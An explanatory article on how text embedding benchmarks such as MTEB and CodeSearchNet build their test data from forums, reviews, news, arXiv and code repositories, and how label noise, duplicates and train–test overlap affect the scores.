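# Where embedding benchmarks get their text, and what overlap with training data does to their scores

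## What is an embedding benchmark, and how does text become a score?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines and chatbots that look up material before answering use embeddings to match questions with documents. An embedding benchmark is a set of datasets and scoring rules for comparing embedding models. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most widely used one, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark.

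Benchmark makers took much of their text from websites, news archives and code repositories, where developers also gather text for training. A model can therefore score high because it represents meaning well or because its training included the test material. To tell which, readers need to know how the benchmark makers produced the test data.

### From sentences to distances

Take three sentences: "The cat is asleep on the sofa", "A kitten naps on the couch" and "The central bank raised interest rates". Suppose a model assigns them the lists (4, 3, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from a common point:

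cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, which are all 5 in this example. The two cat sentences get (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96. The bank sentence gets 0.36 with the first cat sentence and 0.48 with the second. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The cat sentences score close to 1 although they share hardly any words, which is the advantage of embeddings over keyword search.

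Real lists are much longer. The ones Muennighoff and colleagues compared used 1.2 to 16.4 kilobytes per text, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four bytes each.

### Task types and the data they need

MTEB began with eight task types. Each turns distances between embeddings into a score in its own way and needs a different kind of labelled data.

| Task type | Data needed | Procedure | Main metric |
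|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A corpus, queries, and relevance labels linking queries to documents | Rank the whole corpus by similarity to each query | nDCG@10 |
| Reranking | Queries, each with a list of relevant and irrelevant texts | Rank the list by similarity to the query | Mean average precision |
| Classification | Texts with a category label | Train a simple classifier on some embeddings, test it on others | Accuracy |
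| Clustering | Texts with a category label | Group the embeddings automatically, compare the groups with the labels | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Pairs of texts with a label such as "duplicate" or "not duplicate" | Separate the pairs by their similarity | Average precision |
| Semantic textual similarity | Sentence pairs with graded similarity scores | Compare the model's similarities with the scores | Spearman correlation |
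| Bitext mining (pairing of translations) | Sentences in two languages with known matches | Match each sentence with the nearest one in the other language | F1 |
| Summarization | Human and machine summaries, with human ratings of the machine ones | Compare each machine summary with its nearest human summary | Spearman correlation |

Retrieval needs the most data. In the second version of the MTEB software, released in October 2025 (MTEB, 2025), a retrieval dataset has three tables, one each for documents, queries and relevance labels. Each relevance label consists of a query's identifier, a document's identifier and a number. Reranking adds a table of candidates for each query. Any data that can fill the three retrieval tables can become a retrieval test. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an expansion of MTEB in which contributors turned question-answering datasets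 into retrieval tests by using the questions as queries and the answers as documents.

Classification and clustering need only a label for each text. For classification, Enevoldsen and colleagues draw 8 to 16 examples of each label, train a logistic regression (a classifier that separates categories with straight boundaries) on the embeddings of these examples, and apply it to the test texts. They repeat the whole procedure ten times without changing the embedding model. For clustering, an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into as many groups as there are labels, without seeing which text has which label. The software then compares the groups with the labels.

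### How the metrics work

The main retrieval metric, nDCG@10, looks at the first ten results and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. Write rel(i) for the relevance label of the document at rank i, with 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Then

DCG@10 = rel(1)/log₂(2) + rel(2)/log₂(3) + … + rel(10)/log₂(11)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible ranking)

Suppose a query has one relevant document and the model ranks it third. The sum is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. The best possible ranking puts the document first, which gives 1/log₂(2) = 1, so the score is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The score would be 0.63 if the document were at rank 2, 0.29 at rank 10, and 0 at rank 11.

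If a query has two relevant documents, ranked 3rd and 7th, the sum is 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. The best ranking would put them first and second, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 0.83 / 1.63 = 0.51. A dataset's score is the average over its queries. These scores depend on the table of relevance labels, so a document that answers the query but has no label counts as 0.

The other metrics need less explanation:

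- Accuracy is the share of test texts to which the classifier gives the recorded label.
- V-measure is the harmonic mean of two proportions, one for how far each cluster holds only a single label and one for how far each label stays within a single cluster.
- Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, here the order of sentence pairs by recorded score and their order by cosine similarity. Only the order counts, so a model whose similarities all fall between 0.7 and 0.9 can still get a perfect 1.

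Leaderboards multiply these scores by 100 and average them, although they are not on a common scale. In the 2022 comparison, Google's ST5-XXL had the highest English average, 59.51. That average included scores of 82.63 for semantic similarity, 73.42 for classification, 43.71 for clustering and 42.24 for retrieval. Another model had the best retrieval score, 50.25.

Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore rank models by Borda count, which adds up the points each model earns for its rank on each task. This order can differ from the order by average score. On their multilingual benchmark, a model with an average of 52.0 ranks above one with 55.5.

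### Two stages of training

Most current embedding models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to fill in hidden words or to predict the next one. Nobody has to label anything. In the contrastive stage, developers train the network on pairs of texts that belong together, for example a question and a passage that answers it. A common form of the training objective, for a query q, a matching text p and non-matching texts n, is

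loss = −log [ exp(s(q,p)/t) / ( exp(s(q,p)/t) + Σ exp(s(q,n)/t) ) ]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and t a constant that sets how sharply the objective separates near from far. The loss falls as the matching pair moves together and the other texts move away.

Pretraining alone gives poor embeddings. When Muennighoff and colleagues averaged the outputs of BERT, a pretrained network from 2018, it scored 10.59 on English retrieval. GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, scored 21.62.

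Comparing two model families, GTR and ST5, shows how much the choice of training pairs matters. Both start from the same pretrained network and differ only in their later training data. GTR's pairs came from MS MARCO, a large set of search-engine questions with passages. ST5's came from natural language inference data, in which people have marked whether one sentence follows from another. The largest GTR model scored 48.48 on retrieval and 78.38 on semantic similarity, while the largest ST5 model scored 42.24 and 82.63. Each did better than the other on the kind of task its training pairs resembled, which can happen without any test items leaking into the training data.

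Contrastive training needs many pairs, and public labelled datasets are a convenient source. Their makers usually divide them into a training split for training models and a test split for scoring them. Many also set aside a development split for choosing settings. Muennighoff and colleagues scored models on the test splits, except for MS MARCO, where they followed earlier practice and used the development split.

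Split names are only conventions. BUCC, one of MTEB's translation-pairing tests, uses the part of its source dataset named "train". Developers break no rule by training on a benchmark dataset's training split, but their models then learn from text that comes from the same source as the test text and was labelled in the same way. Enevoldsen and colleagues left MS MARCO and Natural Questions out of their newer English benchmark because developers train on them so often.

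### From BEIR to MMTEB

Today's benchmarks go back to BEIR, which Nandan Thakur and colleagues published in 2021. They gathered existing public retrieval datasets on a range of subjects and ran ten search systems on them. BEIR became the standard test of zero-shot retrieval, meaning search on datasets the model has not trained on.

Muennighoff and colleagues built MTEB in 2022 by adding the other task types to BEIR's datasets and scoring, and they tested 33 models on it. MTEB then had 58 datasets in 112 languages, but only 10 of the datasets were multilingual. Enevoldsen and colleagues later observed that the language count came mainly from machine-translated tasks and tasks that pair translations.

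MMTEB, the MTEB team's own expansion of the benchmark, was an open collaboration. It has over 500 tasks, each consisting of a dataset and the code that scores a model on it. The tasks cover more than 250 languages, or over 1,000 languages counting translation pairing. A set of Bible verses in 829 languages adds the most to the language count. English has by far the most tasks, with 290.

Contributors earned 2 points for adding a dataset and 4 for each new language in it, and those who reached 10 points were invited to be co-authors. The organisers concede that a ready-made dataset earned as much as one that needed reformulation and several rounds of review. This presumably favoured data that already existed. Every submission was reviewed, and two small multilingual models had to run on it. Reviewers looked more closely if either model scored near chance or near perfection, or if the two scored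 about the same.

The leaderboard averages scores over only part of the collection. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose 132 of 550 candidate tasks for their main multilingual benchmark. They first removed machine-translated, unclearly licensed and highly specialised datasets, then tasks whose results could be predicted well from the remaining ones. The newer English benchmark has 41 tasks. They also shrank the large retrieval corpora, keeping at most 1,000 queries and the 250 documents per query that existing search models ranked highest. This cut the largest corpora from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. In their initial tests, absolute scores hardly changed and the models ranked in the same order.

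MTEB has kept growing and now covers images as well as text. Its *Retrieval* page lists 431 tasks, its *Classification* page 472 and its *Clustering* page 98. Its *Semantic Similarity* page lists 31 for pairing translations, which brings the total for these four task types to 1,032. The number of independent datasets is much smaller. For example, at least eight of the retrieval tasks come from ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments with their best counterarguments: the English original, a 100-query subset of it, two Persian versions, two Dutch versions, one Polish version and one Vietnamese version.

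### How MTEB records where its data came from

Each task carries a form with descriptive fields, two of which concern origin. One records who made the labels. It has five permitted values, the same in the 2025 paper and on MTEB's *Tasks* page, the current documentation:

- "expert-annotated", for labels by experts;
- "human-annotated", for labels by other people, such as paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform;
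- "derived", for labels read off structure already in the data;
- "LM-generated", for labels from a language model;
- "LM-generated and reviewed", for the same with a check by people.

The other field records how the text itself came about. Enevoldsen and colleagues allowed seven values: "found", "created", "human-translated", "human-translated and localized", "machine-translated", "machine-translated and localized", and "LM-generated and verified". The documentation now lists four more: "machine-translated and verified", "machine-translated and LM verified", "rendered", and "multiple". "Rendered" presumably means text turned into images.

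MTEB publishes these values for each task but gives no totals. Counting the first entries in three of its alphabetical lists gives a rough idea, but those entries are not a random sample, and many of them come from families of related tasks.

| Who made the labels | Retrieval (first 28 of 431) | Clustering (first 32 of 98) | Translation pairing (first 27 of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| derived | 15 | 22 | 3 |
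| human-annotated | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| expert-annotated | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| LM-generated | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| LM-generated and reviewed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not specified | 0 | 4 | 0 |

| How the text came about | Retrieval | Clustering | Translation pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | 22 | 21 | 10 |
| created | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| human-translated | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| human-translated and localized | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| machine-translated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
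| machine-translated and verified | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| machine-translated and LM verified | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LM-generated and verified | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| machine-translated and localized, rendered, multiple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not specified | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 60 retrieval and clustering entries, 43 use found text and 37 have derived labels. People made the labels for 21 of the 27 translation-pairing entries.

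The entries are not fully consistent, because the documentation does not define "found" and "created" and contributors have applied the terms differently. Clustering tasks made from titles and abstracts on arXiv, a server for research papers, are marked "found", while those made in the same way from bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology, are marked "created". Counting the four bioRxiv tasks as found would bring found text to 25 of the 32 clustering entries.

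Both fields may also be left empty, and the minimal example in MTEB's *adding a dataset* guide omits them. Later versions of a task sometimes fill them in. For example, the first version of a German book-blurb task has "not specified" in both fields, and the second has "derived" and "found".

Other entries look like copying errors. The Polish and Vietnamese versions of ArguAna have "Medical" as their subject, and the Vietnamese description names a medical dataset as its source. The Dutch, Polish and Vietnamese versions have three different values for machine translation. Both Persian versions have "found" in the same field, which is very unlikely to be right because the original debate collection is in English. MTEB gives removing machine-translated datasets as an example use of this field, but a filter that relied on it would miss the Persian ones.

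## How are web and news texts turned into tests without new annotation?

Websites and their users already sort, link and rate texts for their own purposes. Forum users link repeated questions, shoppers add star ratings to their reviews, and researchers file their papers under subjects. A benchmark maker can turn this information into labels with a simple rule, such as "posts from the same forum belong together", and get a large test without paying annotators.

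A score on such a test measures how well a model reproduces the rule's output. How much this tells us about the model's handling of meaning depends on the rule, and each rule makes its own errors.

### Duplicate links between forum questions

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, users can mark a new question as a duplicate of an older one. CQADupStack turns these marks into a retrieval test. The newer question is the query, the forum's other questions are the corpus, and the older question counts as relevant. In an invented example, one user asks "How do I move apps to my SD card?" and another marks it as a duplicate of "Can I install apps on external storage?". MTEB has a separate test for each of 12 forums, on subjects from video games to physics. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the smallest test has 17,509 texts and the largest 71,090.

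The score measures how high a model ranks the question that users linked. The task is realistic because a forum could use the same model to show people earlier answers before they post. But users link only the duplicates they notice, and every other duplicate counts as irrelevant. If a model ranks an unlinked duplicate first and the linked one second, its nDCG@10 for that query is 0.63 instead of 1, even though both results would help the person asking. Linked questions may also share more words than unlinked duplicates do, since duplicates with similar wording are easiest for users to find.

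AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, belongs to the same network, but MTEB's test from it does not depend on links alone. Muennighoff and colleagues report that its question pairs were manually labelled as similar or dissimilar. Annotators can recognise a duplicate that no user linked, if it is among the pairs they see.

### Forum of origin

Clustering tests use an even simpler rule, in which the label is the place where somebody posted the text. RedditClustering consists of post titles from 199 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums. A title such as "My sourdough never rises, what am I doing wrong?" (again invented) might have the label "Breadit", a forum for home bakers. The test has 25 sets, each with 100 to 1,000 titles from each of 10 to 50 subreddits. For each set, the software compares the model's groups with the subreddits. A similar test uses titles from 121 Stack Exchange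 forums.

The score measures whether a model separates the communities in which people write, but those communities overlap. The sourdough question would fit equally well in a general baking or cooking forum, yet a model that puts it with the cooking posts loses points. Other titles, such as "What am I doing wrong?", have so little content that they could come from almost any subreddit, and a model can place them only by luck. A perfect score is therefore out of reach, and nobody knows what the highest achievable score is.

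Muennighoff and colleagues also made versions that add the body of the post to the title, which raises the average length in the Reddit data from 65 characters to 728. The added text should help with vague titles, but it does not solve the problem of overlapping communities.

### arXiv categories

Muennighoff and colleagues downloaded the titles and abstracts of research papers from arXiv and used the subject categories as cluster labels. A paper on curves defined by polynomial equations, for instance, might have the label math.AG, which stands for mathematics and, within it, algebraic geometry. They made tests at several levels of detail:

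- main subjects only, such as mathematics and physics;
- subcategories within one subject, such as algebraic geometry and functional analysis;
- subcategories from all subjects at once, so that a model has to separate mathematics from physics and also probability from algebraic topology.

An arXiv paper can have more than one category, but the test keeps only the first. Suppose a paper on searching with language models is listed under cs.CL (computation and language) and then cs.IR (information retrieval). Grouping it with other information-retrieval papers counts as an error, even though cs.IR is one of its categories. This matters most in the detailed tests, where neighbouring fields share many papers.

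The biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv allow only one category per paper, but the choice can still be ambiguous. Someone submitting a paper on the genes of a bacterium, for example, has to choose between genetics and microbiology, and readers might not agree with the choice.

For each of the three servers, MTEB has one test that uses titles alone and one that uses titles and abstracts. Both tests apply the same rule to the same kind of paper, so a model's scores on them are not independent.

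### Citations

SCIDOCS treats a citation as evidence that two papers are related. In the retrieval test, the query is a paper's title, and the relevant documents are papers it cites. MTEB also has a reranking version, in which a model ranks candidate papers based on their titles.

A high score means the model can predict from the text which papers an author would cite. Authors mostly cite work on related subjects, but they also cite tools and standard methods. Thousands of papers on medical images, speech and translation cite the same paper on Adam, a procedure for training neural networks, but an embedding that reflects subject matter should not place it close to all of them. Authors also leave out related work that they do not know about or have no room for, and they cannot cite papers that do not exist yet. The test counts these papers as irrelevant, like the forum duplicates that nobody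 linked.

### Star ratings

Online reviews come with the writer's own rating, which can serve as a sentiment label without new annotation. The AmazonReviews test has reviews in six languages, labeled 0 to 4 for one to five stars. In one item labeled 0, a Spanish customer complains that the shop makes people buy two units but delivers only one, with no way to claim the other. AmazonPolarity reduces the ratings to "positive" and "negative". One of its positive items calls a video game's soundtrack "an absolute masterpiece".

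The score measures how well a simple classifier can recover the rating from the embedding of the text. The rating covers the customer's whole experience, but the text may cover only part of it. The Spanish review is about the delivery and does not mention whether the product is any good. Reviewers also differ in what they mean by three or four stars, so two people can write nearly the same text and give different ratings. Accuracy further distorts the score by treating all errors alike, so predicting four stars for a five-star review lowers the score as much as predicting one star.

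MTEB classifies customer ratings inconsistently. It lists AmazonPolarity as "derived" and AmazonReviews as "human-annotated", though both use the customer's own rating as the label. Anyone who filters the collection for human annotation will also get datasets labeled with star ratings.

### Titles and bodies

Almost every text on the web has a title, so another rule is to use the title as the query and the body as the document that answers it. Each text then provides one query, one document and one relevance label, which is all a retrieval test needs. Large files of such pairs already exist. Muennighoff and colleagues took the posts for their longer Reddit test from one of them, the public dataset reddit-title-body, and the posts for their Stack Exchange test from a similar dataset.

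If a post is titled "Laptop will not wake from sleep" and its body describes the fault, a test can use the title as the query and the body as the correct answer. This measures whether a model can match a short summary with the full text. Titles tend to reuse words from the body, so plain keyword matching may already do well. Only one body counts as correct for each title, so if fifty other posts describe laptops that will not wake, all fifty count as irrelevant. With a title such as "Please help", nobody could tell which body is the correct one. Benchmark makers use the same method for code, with a function's description as the query.

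Title-body files also supply pairs for contrastive training, so test makers and model developers may be working from the same files.

### News topics and clicks

News sites sort their articles into sections, and several tests use these or similar topics as labels. AG News, a collection of English news items, has four labels: world, sports, business, and science and technology. One item labelled business reports that short-sellers on Wall Street are making money again. MTEB also lists a Bengali test with 13 categories and derived labels. For African languages, Enevoldsen and colleagues included MasakhaNEWS, which covers news topics in 16 languages.

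These tests measure whether embeddings separate broad topics. A few words such as "shares" or "striker" are often enough to identify the topic, so a model can do well without representing who did what to whom. As with arXiv categories, some texts fit two labels. A report on the bankruptcy of a football club is both sport and business, but the dataset allows only one label.

The labels in MIND, a dataset from Microsoft's news service, come from logs of which headlines the site showed each reader and which ones the reader clicked. In MTEB's reranking version, the query is the title of one article and the model ranks the titles of others. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the idea as recommending more news to someone reading an article.

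Suppose someone who has read about a change in mortgage rates sees headlines about house prices, a celebrity divorce and a storm, and clicks on the divorce. A test built from clicks then counts the divorce story as relevant and the house-price story as irrelevant. But people click out of curiosity or because a headline is at the top of the page, and they skip related stories they have already read elsewhere. A click is therefore good evidence of interest but weak evidence of similar meaning, so a model that ranks by meaning alone will lose points for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its embeddings.

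### Scraped article pairs: STS22

STS22 comes from a news similarity task at SemEval-2022, part of a series of research competitions on language technology. Unlike the other datasets in this group, it has human labels, because annotators graded how similar two articles are. A typical pair might be a Spanish and an English report on the same earthquake. The test covers 18 language combinations, and its texts average almost 2,000 characters. Its main problems come from how the articles got into the dataset.

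The organisers released the articles' web addresses and a script to download the pages. One competing team joined each article's title and text, then removed stray web addresses and file paths (*HFL at SemEval-2022 Task 8*, 2022). Another team cut copyright lines, cookie notices and photographers' credits, which can make unrelated articles from the same site look alike.

Some texts were missing, most likely because the script could not download the page or separate its text from the layout. A model gives every empty text the same embedding, so the similarity it computes for a pair with an empty text does not reflect the articles that the annotators compared. The commit history in MTEB's *sts22-crosslingual-sts* (2024) has an entry dated 6 July 2024 for removing empty texts. The task list in MTEB's *STS* accordingly includes a second version, STS22.v2, which leaves out pairs in which either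 text is empty.

The test split in MTEB's corrected version, *STS22.v2*, has 3,958 pairs. Muennighoff and colleagues gave 8,060 texts for the original, which would be 4,030 pairs, so the correction probably removed about 70 pairs, or just under 2%. The description of the new version mentions only empty texts, so cookie notices and photo credits may well remain.

### Duplicates, leakage and the 2025 cleaning

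Text collected from the web contains many duplicates. People post the same comment twice, and shops receive hundreds of reviews that consist only of "very good". Duplicates within a test split give some texts extra weight. Duplicates that appear in both the training and test splits are worse, because a classifier can then be trained on a test item and its label.

In May 2025 a contributor to MTEB, AlexeyVatolin (2025), cleaned nine Arabic and Bengali classification datasets with a script. In the merged version the script worked in this order:

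1. Delete empty texts.
2. Delete repeated texts.
3. Delete texts of fewer than three words, except in languages such as Chinese and Thai that do not put spaces between words.
4. Create a test split if the dataset has none.
5. Delete test items that also appear in the training split.
6. Delete identical texts with different labels.

Seven of the nine datasets had only a training split. One of them was AJGT, a set of 1,800 Arabic tweets labeled positive or negative, and AlexeyVatolin noted that MTEB had been fitting and testing on the same data. But each run trained the classifier on only 8 examples per label, so only 16 of the 1,800 test tweets, fewer than 1%, were also training examples.

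The other two datasets had their own test splits, and both overlapped with the training data. In the sarcasm dataset, 130 of the 2,110 test tweets (6.2%) also appeared in the training split. In the Bengali news dataset, the script found 23 of the 15,012 test items in the training split.

AlexeyVatolin tested two small multilingual models, multilingual-e5-small and paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, before and after the cleaning. The changes below are relative, so a fall from 0.609 to 0.586 appears as −3.8%. The second column covers all deletions from all splits.

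| Dataset | Texts deleted | Change for e5-small | Change for MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJGT (tweets) | 116 of 1,800 (6.4%) | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| Hotel reviews | 8 of 2,048 (0.4%) | −1.2% | +3.7% |
| Online store reviews | 461 of 2,415 (19.1%) | +0.9% | −9.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 208 of 8,364 (2.5%) | −1.0% | +3.1% |
| Tweet emotion | 31 of 2,048 (1.5%) | −1.4% | +3.7% |
| Tweet sarcasm | 465 of 10,547 (4.4%) | −3.8% | 0.0% |
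| Bengali news topics | 311 of 240,580 (0.1%) | −8.3% | −10.8% |
| Bengali hate speech | 252 of 3,418 (7.4%) | −1.1% | −4.9% |
| Bengali sentiment | 1,715 of 11,807 (14.5%) | −4.6% | −9.4% |

Twelve of the 18 scores fell and six rose. The table does not show that faulty data had inflated the scores by the amount they fell. The Bengali news dataset lost the smallest share of its texts but had the largest falls for both models. In an earlier draft, AlexeyVatolin had deleted nearly the same number of its test items, 24 instead of 25, and the scores had hardly moved (+0.8% and −0.3%). Most of the later drop probably comes from which texts the software happened to draw. For the seven datasets without a test split, the new split also changed which texts the models were scored on.

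The sarcasm result fits this reading. Each run trains the classifier on 16 of the 8,437 training tweets. If each of the 130 leaked items has one copy in the training split, a run will include 130 × 16 / 8,437 ≈ 0.25 of these copies on average, so the overlap can hardly have affected scores under MTEB's own procedure. It would matter much more if a developer trained an embedding model on the whole training split, because the model would then have seen 6% of the test tweets.

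The e5 model was ahead of the other model on all nine datasets both before and after the cleaning, although its lead on the restaurant reviews shrank from 0.032 to 0.007. Two models are too few to show that cleaning would leave rankings unchanged in general.

The order of the steps also affects which items are removed. An earlier draft of the script checked for contradictory labels before deleting repeated texts, and it removed 222 items with such labels from the hate speech dataset. The merged version deletes repeats first, so it finds no contradictions there. It presumably keeps one copy of each text that had contradictory labels, with whichever label was on that copy.

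MTEB kept the old datasets. Its reviewers asked for the corrected versions to be added as new tasks with ".v2" in the name so that earlier results would stay comparable. Under the general policy described in *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), each task refers to a fixed revision of its data, and maintainers issue a new version when they find duplicates or mislabelled examples. Because faulty and corrected versions exist side by side, readers have to check which one a published score refers to. Descriptions can also be out of date. MTEB's entry for the corrected AJGT gives 900 tweets each for training and testing, as in an earlier draft, but the final cleaning report implies 842 each.

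AlexeyVatolin planned to run the script on all tasks. MTEB's classification list now has corrected versions of many tasks besides the Arabic and Bengali ones, including Polish shop reviews, Danish tweets, arXiv papers, English banking questions and AmazonPolarity.

MTEB has also removed duplicates from STSBenchmark, a semantic similarity dataset of sentence pairs scored by humans. According to its Hugging Face page, STSBenchmark.v2 leaves out pairs that occur twice in the validation or test split or that also occur in another split. It has 1,485 validation pairs and 1,362 test pairs, which is 15 and 17 fewer than in 2022.

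Exact matching misses near copies, as two of the sample pairs on the same page show. One compares "A woman is slicing an onion" with "A man is cutting an onion" and has a score of 2.75. The other is identical except for a typing error, "cutting and onion", and has a score of 3.2. Finding near copies takes fuzzier methods, which can also delete texts that are similar but distinct.

### Is found text worth its faults?

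The strongest argument for found text is scale. AmazonPolarity has 400,000 test reviews and the arXiv clustering data has over 730,000 texts, while BIOSSES, a biomedical similarity test, has 100 sentence pairs scored by annotators. Larger tests reduce chance variation in scores. For a model with accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 test items, 2 with 2,000 and 0.2 with 400,000.

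Found text is also natural, because people wrote it for other people. It contains the spelling mistakes, slang and missing context that a search engine has to handle and that sentences written for a test often lack. It is also cheap enough to cover languages for which nobody would fund annotation.

Whether scale makes up for wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Suppose a test has two labels and a share e of them is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then gets a measured accuracy of

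a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, but the better model still scores higher. In a large test, random errors at this rate do little harm to a comparison between models.

Most of these errors are systematic, however. Unlinked duplicates, second categories and unclicked headlines lower the score of any model that groups texts sensibly but differently from the website. A larger sample makes the scores more precise but does not remove this bias. A high score on CQADupStack is good evidence that a model will find repeated questions in a forum, because its labelling rule is close to that use. Scores based on clicks or first-listed categories are weaker evidence of how well a model represents meaning.

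Cleaning scripts can find empty texts and exact copies, but someone has to read both questions to recognise that a duplicate link between them is missing.

### Licences and vanished pages

Benchmark makers do not always know on what terms they may redistribute texts from the web. In MTEB's list of 48 semantic similarity tasks, 27 have "not specified" in the licence field, including both versions of STS22. The arXiv classification task has the same entry. Enevoldsen and colleagues cut the candidates for their multilingual benchmark from 550 tasks to 343, partly because some licences were unclear.

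A listed licence does not settle how a dataset's text may be used. AmazonPolarity is listed under Apache 2.0, a software licence, but whoever chose it may not have held the rights to the customers' reviews. AmazonReviews instead refers to separate terms for Amazon's review data.

The SemEval task released web addresses instead of articles, which avoids republishing other people's work. But pages change and disappear, so two teams that run the download script a year apart can end up with different tests. MTEB's copy of STS22 contains the article texts, so every model gets the same input. It also preserves any errors from that download and keeps articles available after their publishers have taken them down. Stored forum posts and tweets likewise remain available after users delete the originals.

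## How is code turned into a retrieval test?

In code repositories, programmers often describe a function in a short note next to it, called a docstring in Python. A benchmark maker can use the note as a query and the function as the document to retrieve. Programming exercises supply similar pairs, because each has a problem statement and a known solution.

The labels in both cases are derived, so they have the same faults as labels taken from forums and news sites. With code, function names can also reveal the answer, and programmers copy a lot of code from one project to another.

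### From repository to test pair

Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, describe how they made a widely used set of such pairs from GitHub, a site that hosts public code. They worked in this order:

1. Choose public repositories that at least one other project uses and whose licence allows redistribution. Leave out forks, which are copies of other repositories.
2. Run a parser, a program that recognises the grammar of a programming language, to cut out each function whole, along with any documentation.
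3. Keep the functions that have documentation, and shorten it to the first paragraph so that it is closer in length to a search query.
4. Delete pairs with fewer than three words of documentation or three lines of code. Also delete constructors, standard methods and functions with "test" in their names.
5. Find near-duplicate functions and keep one copy of each.
6. Put 80% of the pairs in the training split, 10% in the validation split and 10% in the test split.

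This gave about 2 million pairs in six programming languages. To score a model, Husain and colleagues used a test function's documentation as the query and had the model rank that function among 999 others.

Some comments are out of date and no longer describe the code. A more basic problem is that the same person usually writes the function and its documentation at the same time, in the same words. Someone searching for the code hasn't seen it and may use different words.

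### Automatic pairs against expert judgments

CodeSearchNet also has a small test with human labels. Husain and colleagues took 99 queries, based on common Bing searches that led people to code, and used their own search systems to retrieve ten functions per query in each language. Volunteer programmers graded the results from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exact match). They gave 4,026 grades, more than half for Python. When two or more people graded the same result, their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 after correction for chance.

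The two tests favoured different models. On the automatic pairs, a neural network that takes word order into account scored 0.70 and a simpler one that ignores it scored 0.62. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. On the expert-graded queries, the simpler model did best. Husain and colleagues attribute this to its strength at keyword matching, and suggest that documentation is a poor substitute for real queries. The annotators often saw functions that did the opposite of what the query asked, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

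### What a shared name gives away

This invented Python function could come from any repository:

```python
def largest_gap(values):
    """Find the largest gap between values."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    pairs = zip(ordered, ordered[1:])
    return max(b - a for a, b in pairs)
```

The docstring becomes the query. How much of the query a model can find again in the code depends on what the benchmark maker removes:

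| Version of the function | Query words still in it |
|---|---|
| Complete | all six |
| Without the docstring | largest, gap, values |
| Without the docstring and the first line (the signature) | values |
| Without the docstring, and with every name the programmer chose replaced | none |

In the complete version, a model can find the function by matching identical strings. Without the docstring, the function's name still gives most of the answer. In the last version, a model has to recognise that sorting numbers and taking the greatest difference between neighbours yields the largest gap.

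*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,245 pairs in C and C++ to measure how the names in code affect retrieval scores. It replaced the names first with placeholders such as `func_a`, then with random names. The table gives nDCG scores for two commercial models.

| Model and type of function | Original names | Placeholders | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3, standard library only | 89.0 | 87.6 | 83.9 |
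| Voyage-code-3, project's own data types | 94.1 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| Voyage-code-3, with helper functions | 89.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| OpenAI large, standard library only | 83.6 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| OpenAI large, project's own data types | 85.9 | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| OpenAI large, with helper functions | 83.8 | 34.8 | 33.3 |

Voyage-code-3 lost only 1.4 points on self-contained functions when placeholders replaced the names, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on names instead of the code's logic is too strong for that model. The big losses came on functions that use a project's own data types or helpers, where replacing the names would also deprive a human reader of information. The models were also doing more than matching identical words, since the language model that wrote the queries was told to avoid names from the code, and keyword search scored below 20 even on the original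 functions.

Names don't help distinguish working code from a broken copy. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) paired 939 correct Python functions with up to four copies each, every one with a bug introduced by a single edit. In the example above, such an edit might change `max` to `min`. The best of 23 embedding set-ups, which used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always had working code in its top ten but ranked it first for only 33.1% of queries. Choosing at random among the five versions would give about 20%. Real corpora will not always contain such close copies, but the result shows that a high docstring-matching score is little evidence of correctness.

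### Exercises as retrieval tasks

Researchers wrote or collected many programming exercises to test models that generate code. HumanEval has 164 handwritten Python problems, MBPP has 974 short ones from crowd workers, APPS collects problems from sites such as Codeforces, and DS-1000 covers data science. In the original tests, a model writes a program and the test software runs it. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all four among existing retrieval tests.

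For *CoIR*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the APPS problem statements as queries and the solutions as the corpus. They dropped problems that had no recorded solution, which left 5,000 training queries and 3,765 test queries. The retrieval version doesn't involve running any code, so a model gets credit only for finding the recorded solution.

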